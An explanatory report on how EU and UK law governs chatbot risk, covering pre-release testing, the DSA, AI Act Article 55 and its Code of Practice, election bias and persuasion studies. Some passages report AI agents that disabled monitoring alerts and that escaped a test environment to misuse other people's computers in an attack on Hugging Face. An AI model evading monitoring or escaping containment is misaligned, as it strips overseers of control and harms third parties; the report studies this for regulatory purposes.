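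The researchers also compared the method with a common kind of safety test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, on nine categories of forbidden content. The simulation gave the better estimate of the real rate in six of the nine, and it doesn't need a specially designed test for each type of failure. This is good evidence that providers can predict many failure rates before release, and it weakens any claim that a chatbot's behaviour can't be known until the public uses it.

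The method still has limits that matter for a legal duty. The researchers name two sources of error. People's conversations change from one model to the next, and the simulated setting may differ from the live product, especially when the model uses tools. The first could be a serious problem in the wizard case, because by the third hour an old conversation contains dozens of replies from the old model, and the teenager might have said something quite different to the new one. Rare harms also remain hard to measure, because a random sample of real conversations needs as many clean results as any other random sample. A company launching its first chatbot has no old conversations to use, and a company that only publishes weights has none either.

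### What a provider can do before and after release

Because no single test is enough, the EU code combines several methods. Before release, a provider tests what the model can do, including through red-teaming and "open-ended testing", in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed list of questions. When deciding whether the risk is acceptable, the provider must leave a safety margin for abilities its tests missed and for safeguards that people may get around. It must also write down in advance the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold.

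After testing, the provider can release the model in stages. If the first stage produces a million conversations, a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations should appear about ten times. 10,000 tests would probably have missed it. Some people are hurt before the provider can fix the problem, so staged release is better suited to minor failures than deadly ones. It also works only if the provider can recognise those ten conversations among the million.

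Under the code, providers should keep monitoring a model after release through user feedback, outside research and records of how people use it. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety case, it must finish a new assessment before making the change available, a point on which the platform laws are less clear.

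Monitoring can fail too. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do this, a lack of alerts isn't good evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

### California's case against OpenAI

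On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" when it announced it in July. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls it "entirely foreseeable". Both descriptions can be true, since a careful company would prepare for some events that have never happened before.

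The state says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its own models were capable of them and behaved unpredictably, yet ran experiments without the safeguards it included in released products. The complaint also says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had got out of the test environment and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

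If OpenAI "ignored" the signs, it foresaw the danger itself. If it "missed" them, California has to argue that a careful developer would have noticed, and the court would need some idea of what careful developers do. OpenAI has publicly answered that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. This may help it argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it is a poor argument that the danger was unforeseeable, because OpenAI could have expected a problem that every lab has identified.

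The state's most striking number does not by itself show that OpenAI could have foreseen the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The complaint also describes similar attacks that OpenAI and others identified after the one on Hugging Face. Only incidents that OpenAI knew about, or should have known about, before July help to show that it could have foreseen the attack. If the company discovered most of the 80 afterwards, they are better evidence of poor monitoring and of what it can foresee now.

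The court may never have to decide what "foreseeable" means. California is suing under its unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the public shares. A judge could find that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards without ruling on whether it should have expected this attack. The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, the profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

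The case also shows how early a model provider may need to start assessing risk. Under the DSA or the OSA, Clipfield assesses live streaming before users get it, which is early enough because an unreleased feature can't broadcast anything. But an experimental agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it, so the provider would have to assess the risks of the test before starting it.

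### Is foreseeability the wrong test?

A foreseeability test can reward companies for knowing little. Courts and regulators can reduce this problem by asking what a careful company would have known, but if the whole industry tests too little, a company that is careful by industry standards won't know much either. The test also becomes unreliable after an accident, when the warning signs are easy to pick out from everything else the company had on file.

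Two other approaches do not depend on what the provider could have predicted at launch. One requires the provider to keep monitoring the product, report harm and fix problems. The other is strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the company was careful. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the Florida attorney general's June 2026 lawsuit includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance.

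Strict liability would give providers a reason to look for risks that no regulator has thought of, since ignorance would no longer save them money. But it applies after the harm, and someone still has to prove that the product was defective and caused it. It is hard to decide whether one terrible answer in 10 million makes a chatbot defective. Liability also gives providers little help in deciding what to do before launch. For the worst harms, such as a large attack on a hospital network, compensation may come far too late.

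Continuing duties are more promising, and existing laws already contain some, such as the DSA's yearly reassessment, though a year is too long for a chatbot that changes every month. Even a much stricter duty can't replace foresight completely, because the provider has to decide what to monitor. If nobody at the company thinks of long conversations as a risk, it may count complaints and blocked requests for years without ever examining what happens in the third hour of a conversation.

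It seems sensible to keep foreseeability as the standard for the assessment before release, but apply it to kinds of harm rather than individual conversations. Regulators could then judge whether a provider used good methods, looked at what had happened to similar models and tested the riskiest uses most thoroughly. After release, the standard should become stricter as the provider learns more. For example, a provider that had no reason to expect a particular failure in January shouldn't be fined for the first case, but if it has received forty reports of that failure by March, it can no longer claim that the next case was unforeseeable.

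## Can a model's effects on elections, children and public debate be measured?

The DSA requires a designated service to assess its effects on elections, civic debate, media pluralism, minors and mental well-being. These effects occur after people read a chatbot's answers, so counting bad answers is only part of the assessment. If a chatbot tends to recommend one party, for example, its provider would need to know how often it does this, how many voters ask it for advice, how many of them change their vote, and whether that could alter the election result. Outsiders can test the chatbot's answers and run experiments on persuasion, but only the provider can see how many voters ask for advice.

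### Wrong answers and biased advice

About a week before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published a test of four well-known chatbots as voting advisers. It compared them with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online tools that match voters to parties. *AP warns: chatbots give biased voting advice* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked. One chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. Four parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), hardly ever appeared, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly (University of Amsterdam, 2025).

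A provider could easily run this test. It could invent a voter who agrees with the CDA on everything, check whether the chatbot recommends the CDA, and repeat this with thousands of other invented voters before each election. The test measures bias in the advice but does not show whether any real voter asked for advice or followed it. According to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, the authority thought the bias was not deliberate. The DSA also covers unintended effects.

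Danish researchers got a similar result in the spring of 2026. All the most popular chatbots favoured certain parties, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). The researchers gave a candidate questionnaire from Denmark's 2022 election to the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Voters who use the apps might get different advice, because the companies add their own instructions and perhaps a web search.

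The largest study of AI assistants' answers about news also dates from October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy errors in 20%, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). Gemini raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the others, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC. The journalists were well qualified to judge, but chatbots compete with their employers for audiences, and the EBU was pressing regulators to act. The figures are also more than a year old, and the products have changed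 since.

Later tests are more mixed. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). Because the test had only 30 questions, even a chatbot that answered all of them correctly could fail on up to about one in ten similar questions. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots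 got facts right but showed poor judgement about context, which can subtly legitimise conspiracy theories.

These results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The broadcasters marked an answer down for a missing source, while NPR and NewsGuard checked whether answers challenged a lie. A provider that chose its own test could honestly publish either a flattering figure or an alarming one. To compare providers, a regulator would have to set the questions and marking scheme in advance.

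Media pluralism is harder to measure than accuracy. If ChatGPT summarises a local newspaper's investigation, the newspaper can count the readers who click through to its website, but only OpenAI can count those who read the summary and stop there. Even with both figures, someone would have to estimate how many of those people would have visited its website without ChatGPT.

### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

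Chatbots are very persuasive under good conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems moved opinions almost 14 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did. They beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

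The AI's advantage over debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. It seems to have won mainly by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 under those limits. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders made things up. A provider therefore can't rely on users to notice and discount a chatbot's mistakes.

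Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Other experiments suggest what a provider could report about its own model. According to PsyPost, a conversation of about six minutes moved support for a US presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, so a provider can't assume that another company's results apply to its own model.

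Experiments can also test a mitigation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had chatbots discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The chatbots could raise belief in a theory as well as lower it, but they became far less effective at raising it when told to give only accurate information. A provider could cite a result like this in its risk assessment as evidence that a safeguard works.

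All these participants had agreed to a conversation with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of normal use, one group spent eight weeks with a version that argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

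The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on votes could be zero. A more sensitive three-question index showed a small shift. In an electorate with 2 million chatbot users, a 1-point shift among them would be 20,000 votes, with an interval from 32,000 votes lost to 74,000 gained.

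The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject heard the argument more than twice as often and were no more persuaded. A passing remark probably persuades people much less than a conversation devoted to the subject.

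Comparing 1 point with 21 also exaggerates the difference somewhat. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but much of the covert argument was days or weeks old by the time they measured its effect. If changes in opinion fade as they did in the British experiments, the 21 points would have shrunk considerably within months.

The experiment is reassuring about the risk from a company quietly instructing its chatbot to promote a policy. It provides much less evidence about the Dutch problem, in which the voter raises the subject and the chatbot gives biased advice. No study described here measures how many votes such advice changes.

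Some writers are reassured by the lack of visible influence. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) expects persuasive ability to be hard to turn into real influence. The field experiment supports them. But outsiders can't see what chatbots tell voters, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be on a public platform.

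A provider could measure small effects better than a university can. With the American design, researchers would need roughly 37,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 1 point on the vote. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's European users. OpenAI could hardly give thousands of Europeans a deliberately biased chatbot to see how they vote. But if it found a bias several months before an election, it could release the correction to half its users first, survey both halves, and then give the correction to everyone.

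### How often do people ask about politics?

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published some of the missing usage figures in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). It analysed 250,000 American conversations from one week in September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for.

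The smallest figure represents about 25 conversations, so it is very sensitive to classification errors. If an automated classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 1,000, it would produce about 250 false alarms in the sample, ten times the number of real requests. A small share can still involve many voters. At that rate, a provider with 100 million conversations in the week before an election would receive about 10,000 requests for voting advice.

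The share also changes quickly. On election day in November, more than 5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September figure, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). A yearly risk assessment based on an ordinary week would miss this increase. People were also much more likely to ask Claude for help with a decision in obscure contests, such as elections for judges. Biased advice may matter most there, because voters have heard little else about the candidates.

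Anthropic chose what to count and published the results voluntarily. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used aggregate data released by the company and also found that people mostly wanted information rather than recommendations. But counts of topics can't show whether Claude's answers were accurate or fair. To show that, Anthropic would have to grade a sample of the answers and publish the error rate, along with the number of people who received them. The number of people matters because one voter can start dozens of conversations.

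### Children and people in distress

Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months, but Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives that figure for ages 11 to 17 only. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of adults use them. Of the children who used chatbots, 53% had done so for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to.

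The survey measures what children say they do and does not establish that any of them was harmed. A child who chats for company may simply enjoy it, while another who asks for "advice" may depend on the chatbot far more. The 9% is also about 150 children at most, too few to study a harm that affects one child in a thousand.

Companies can count signs of distress on a much larger scale. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that was more than a million people a week. The estimate shows that the problem is large enough to deserve serious work, but not whether ChatGPT made those people safer or less safe. A rise in the share could mean that ChatGPT was upsetting people, or that more people who were already upset were turning to it.

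The provider can see whether its chatbot suggested a helpline, whether the user kept talking, and whether they came back the next day. It usually can't see what happened to them after they closed the app. Their family, school or doctor may know, but would not normally tell a chatbot company. To measure harm, researchers would have to follow a large group of consenting young people and have access to both their conversations and some record of their health. A provider could learn something more quickly by introducing a new safeguard for some users before others and asking both groups how they were a week later.

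The provider has to look at whole conversations. Ofcom's discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* considers risks that build up over time, as Children of the Digital Age explains. If a teenager asks a chatbot to settle every quarrel with her friends, each reply may be sensible even as she gradually stops talking to them.

### What researcher access could open up

Because most chatbot conversations are private, outside researchers have to study them indirectly. The simplest way is to ask a chatbot questions, as the Dutch authority did. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders who regularly ask the same questions could detect a change. But these tests show how a chatbot answers a stranger, and it may answer differently when it remembers months of someone's conversations. Other researchers have studied young people's real conversations,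 but could read only what the young people typed, not the replies.

From January 2027, OpenAI will have to give researchers more under the DSA. Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible on the service, and researchers at non-profit organisations can use it without going through the vetting procedure. It is valuable on a video site but offers little on ChatGPT, which shows most answers to one person. Article 40(4) is more promising because vetted researchers can also use it to check whether the company's mitigations are adequate, as Vermeulen and Lemoine explain. Nobody has yet tried this on ChatGPT, so what it could add is partly a guess:

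| What an assessor wants to know | Who can find out now | What Article 40(4) could add |
|---|---|---|
| How often answers are wrong or biased | Anyone who tests the chatbot | The company's unpublished test results |
| How many people get those answers | The provider | Counts by topic, country and language |
| Whether the answers change opinions | Researchers with volunteers, or the provider with its users | Results of experiments the provider has already run |
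| Whether distressed users come to harm | Families, doctors and schools, in individual cases | Very little, because the provider rarely knows |

If OpenAI had never measured how often ChatGPT misleads Hungarian voters, it could object that it doesn't have the data, although it would still have the conversations needed to work it out. It could also argue that the designation doesn't cover conversations without a web search, and so the researchers' rights don't either.

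Privacy is a better reason for caution, because removing the name from an intimate conversation does not make it anonymous. Researchers could often use totals, or run their analysis on the company's own computers and take away only the results. But if they receive only totals, they have to trust how the company sorted the conversations, and the American election figures show how much the sorting matters for rare requests. Independent researchers would need to check at least a small sample of conversations, perhaps from users who had consented.

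Researchers would also have no right under Article 40 to data from a companion app that the Commission has not designated, however many teenagers use it.

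## How does the EU's risk duty for general-purpose models compare?

The DSA's risk-assessment duty applies to a model only when the model is part of a designated service. The AI Act's risk duty applies to the model itself, however few people use it, but only if the model is among the most capable in the world. That duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching it.

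### Which models count

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties under the Act, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Only models with "systemic risk" bring a duty to assess and reduce risk. Article 3(65) defines that risk by three features:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
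- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products that companies build on it.

No official ranking shows which models are the most advanced, so the law also uses a number. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for every weight in the model and every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would therefore need:

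6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This model is just over the threshold. If it were trained on 8 trillion tokens, it would need 0.96 × 10²⁵ operations and be just under, though users might not notice any difference.

A provider above the threshold can try to show that its model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, which include the number of weights and the quality or size of the training data.

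### The four duties in Article 55

The full text is in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, on a website that this AI-safety campaign group runs about the Act. Providers of models with systemic risk must:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming, and document the red-teaming;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
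- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model, and the computers and buildings that house it, against cyberattacks.

The cybersecurity duty has no equivalent in Article 34 of the DSA. Someone who stole Clipfield's recommender would still need Clipfield's videos and users to make it useful, but a stolen general-purpose model works as well for the thief as for its owner.

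The reference to development could matter for unreleased models like those in the attack on Hugging Face, because the platform laws apply to them too late. It's uncertain whether the AI Act would apply in time, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. If a company later releases the model, its assessment must include the risks from developing it, but a company that never releases the model could argue that it owed no assessment.

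Article 55 leaves the methods to codes of practice and technical standards. Until Europe's standards bodies publish an official standard, a provider can demonstrate compliance by following a code or by convincing the Commission that another method is adequate. Article 55 grants a presumption of conformity only for following official standards, and the EU's code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) nevertheless says that companies following the code benefit from the presumption. The safe harbour in Ofcom's codes gives companies more certainty than the EU's code does.

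### The Code of Practice, step by step

Independent experts spent nine months drafting the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way for any model the duty covers.

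A signatory first writes a general framework for all its models. The framework sets out when the company will run tests, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and when it expects its models to reach the next level of danger. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy, then follows a cycle for each model. Suppose a provider is about to release a model that is unusually good at biology.

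**Identifying risks.** Every signatory must assess four risks:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: the model helps someone carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier or more damaging.
- *Harmful manipulation*: someone uses the model to strategically distort what large populations, or people with important decisions to make, believe or do.

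The provider then writes scenarios for each. In one, a person with no laboratory training uses the biology model to try to produce a dangerous virus.

To analyse a risk, the provider gathers evidence from outside the model, such as research papers and past incidents, and tests the model itself. It could give the model to one group of novices and only a search engine to another, then compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in task. The testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it. The Code suggests that at least 20 working days is enough for most kinds of test. The provider then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, as a number or a rating such as "moderate".

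Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one the company has already assessed, or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. A company that finds nobody qualified must take the extra uncertainty into account.

**Deciding what is acceptable.** For each of the four risks, the provider defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. In biology, a model at a lower level might save an expert time, while one at a higher level might let a novice do an expert's work. If the risk is unacceptable with a safety margin added, the provider can't proceed until it has reduced the risk. This may mean delaying the release, restricting who can use the model or withdrawing it.

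The DSA has no such stopping rule, so a platform does not have to define in advance what would make it cancel a feature. The Code's rule is only as strict as the levels the company sets for itself, though the company has to justify them to the AI Office.

**Mitigating.** The provider could filter the training data, block certain requests, release the model first to vetted users or keep the weights private. These safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them. The provider must also protect the weights from insiders and outside hackers. The Code's benchmark for outside hackers is a team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A model is exempt from the security rules if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. After adding safeguards, the provider repeats the assessment.

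A company must give the AI Office a report on its model by the time the model goes on sale. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The samples let the Office check how the company scored the answers. The company updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

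A company doesn't need a licence or other approval from the AI Office before it releases the model. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 working days late, as long as it supplies a shorter one at once. The public may therefore be using the biology model for three weeks before the Office sees the detailed results.

### How other risks enter

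Besides the four named risks, the Code requires providers to list other possible systemic risks, drawing on examples such as public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. At this stage the list is about as broad as the DSA's. Providers then keep only the risks that meet the definition in Article 3(65), including the requirement that they be "specific" to the most advanced capabilities.

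Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings of "specific":

1. The whole category of risk exists only in the most advanced models. This would exclude far too much, because older models can also help with cyberattacks.
2. The level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models.
3. The risk comes from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. This would let in many everyday harms.

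They would like a more open definition but conclude that the second meaning prevails. That meaning fits the threshold in Article 51 and the Commission's guidelines, which treat high-impact capabilities as more than the ordinary ability to write text or make images. On its page about the Code, the European Commission (2025) also describes systemic risks as "risks from the most advanced models".

The result for the friendly wizard is odd, because a harm that every chatbot causes is easier to exclude from the assessment than one that only the best models cause. Suppose a new model encourages self-harm in 20 out of 10,000 conversations with distressed teenagers, and a cheap older model does so in 25. The provider could drop the risk because it isn't specific to the most advanced models, although 20 is still far too many. The provider would have to include the risk if the new model's greater persuasiveness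 made the harm significantly worse.

The biased voting advice that the Dutch data protection authority found would probably be excluded too. Harmful manipulation means *strategic* distortion, and the authority didn't think the bias was deliberate. A provider could still list the bias as a risk to democratic processes, but would then have to show that advanced models make it worse.

The definition also causes a similar problem by requiring a risk to have a significant impact on the "Union market", which sounds like it means economic damage. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market. This is a sensible reading of a law that protects those rights, but they acknowledge that the wording isn't conclusive.

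### The two laws side by side

Some of the AI Act's features below come from the Code, which binds only companies that choose to follow it.

| | DSA, Articles 34 to 42 | AI Act, Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 45 million monthly EU users, then designation | Capabilities of the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designation |
| Object assessed | A service and its related systems | A model, including how companies are likely to build it into products |
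| Risks | Four broad groups, including effects of lawful content | Four named risks, plus any others that meet the definition |
| Timing | Every year, and before launching a critical new feature | Before release and before significant changes, with monitoring throughout |
| Outside audit | Yearly audit of compliance | No yearly audit, but outsiders test the model, with exceptions |
| Publication | Assessment and audit results, with redactions | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risks |
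| Researcher access | Vetted researchers can obtain internal data | No general right to data, but selected evaluators get free access to the model |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Code lets outside evaluators see some things that an auditor under the DSA might never ask for. After release, the provider must give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. This access is useful for finding out what a model can do, but less so for finding out how it affected users, because evaluators have no right to the company's usage data.

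The structure of the AI Act's duty looks borrowed from the DSA, which became law two years earlier. Palumbo (2025), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, treats the two as a single regulatory model. Both apply only to the highest-risk companies, which assess the risks they pose to vaguely defined public interests, and both give the Commission exclusive power to supervise those companies. The phrase "systemic risk" comes from banking, where it means the risk that one failure will set off others until the whole system is in danger.

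The Code's methods have more in common with safety engineering. Engineers have long added safety margins to bridges, and airlines investigate near misses as well as crashes. The Code similarly includes margins for abilities that tests missed, reviews after near misses, and limits that the company sets before it knows the test results. Its management rules resemble a bank's, since the executive who monitors risk can't also run research or product development.

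Palumbo's main objection applies to both laws. When a law protects something as vague as "society as a whole", companies and the Commission end up making political choices that he thinks EU treaties reserve for legislators. Testing whether a model helps novices grow a virus is a technical task, but the decision about how much extra epidemic risk the public should accept is a political one, and under the Code the company makes it first.

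### When one company is under both laws

OpenAI has had duties under the AI Act for its most capable models since August 2025, and its first DSA assessment of ChatGPT is due in January 2027. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, when a model is part of a designated service, a company that follows the DSA's risk rules should be presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties, "unless significant systemic risks not covered by" the DSA emerge. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rules on their own.

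If OpenAI added a new model to ChatGPT in March 2027, the presumption would help least with the most dangerous risks. Article 34's list doesn't mention people losing control of a model, and the DSA assessment doesn't require OpenAI to protect the weights from theft. OpenAI also sells its models to other companies, and an assessment of ChatGPT covers little of what those companies' products will do. The presumption is more useful where both laws cover the same risk, such as someone using ChatGPT to manipulate voters. OpenAI would still need to complete most of the Code's assessment, though it could refer to other reports it has already given the AI Office.

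Other harms fall mainly under the DSA. If ChatGPT searches the web and gives a voter the wrong polling date, the DSA assessment should cover this as a risk to elections, while the AI Act would probably exclude it because older models make the same mistake. Both laws might fail to cover a conversation in which a sixteen-year-old talks to ChatGPT for two hours about wanting to die, without triggering a search. OpenAI could argue that the DSA designation covers only search, and that the AI Act doesn't apply because the risk isn't specific to advanced models. Either argument could fail, but if both succeeded, no EU law would require a systemic-risk assessment of such conversations.

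The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, determines who supervises the products built on these models. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the AI Office exclusive power to enforce the AI Act against AI systems that are part of a designated service. The office has the same power when the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system, with some exceptions, such as certain medical and law-enforcement products. ChatGPT meets both conditions, so the Commission enforces both laws against OpenAI, for both the model and the chatbot.

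Supervision is more divided if Clipfield licenses its chatbot from an outside developer. The AI Office then supervises the developer, while the Commission supervises Clipfield under the DSA. A national authority enforces Clipfield's duties as a user of AI under the AI Act. National authorities that suspect a company the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will act.

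A single supervisor may still not examine the whole product. Hacker and colleagues want companies to assess the model and the platform together, because a recommender can spread one harmful output to millions of people. They note that the Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus left advance investigations of such combined products entirely to its DSA team. That team would need to understand the model as well as the feed.

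The Omnibus also bans some AI products. Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal to sell an AI system meant for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or for making child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers other systems if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company has no adequate safeguards. It applies regardless of how many users a product has or how large its model is, so it can cover Grok's separate app, which the Commission's DSA case against X does not.

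### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues, whose final version appeared at an academic conference in June 2026, sort AI-related systemic risks by how the failure spreads:

- *Single model.* Many companies rely on one model, so its mistakes turn up everywhere at once. A biased model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation.
- *Several models.* Different models fail together because they have similar designs or training data. Trading systems might all sell during the same market panic.
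- *Model and platform.* A platform multiplies the harm a model causes, as X did with Grok's images.
- *Model and institution.* A police force, bank or government builds a model into its decisions. Biased crime predictions, for example, can send police back to the same neighbourhoods.

Risks at the level of several models are the hardest to fit into either law, because each company assesses only its own product. The paper argues that both laws overlook interactions between AI agents. This slightly overstates the gap in the Code, which lists collusion and conflict between models as possible sources of risk, but a provider can't easily test how its agents will behave around a competitor's.

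The final version applies both laws to three kinds of harm. One is large-scale discrimination, which the DSA explicitly lists. The researchers think the AI Act covers it too, although they find mixed evidence on whether more advanced models are more biased. Part of their argument is that the best models have the most uses, but a sceptic could reply that this makes the harm widespread, not specific to advanced capabilities.

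The DSA and the AI Act differ most clearly on false information invented by AI. The DSA covers it when it affects elections or people's rights on a designated service. Under the AI Act, it is harder to call a frontier risk because better models usually make fewer things up, even if people believe their errors more readily. In one study the paper cites, the rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. These models are old, but the legal problem remains.

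The researchers argue that both laws cover environmental damage. This seems their least convincing conclusion about the DSA, since Article 34 never mentions the environment and they have to rely on its references to health and fundamental rights.

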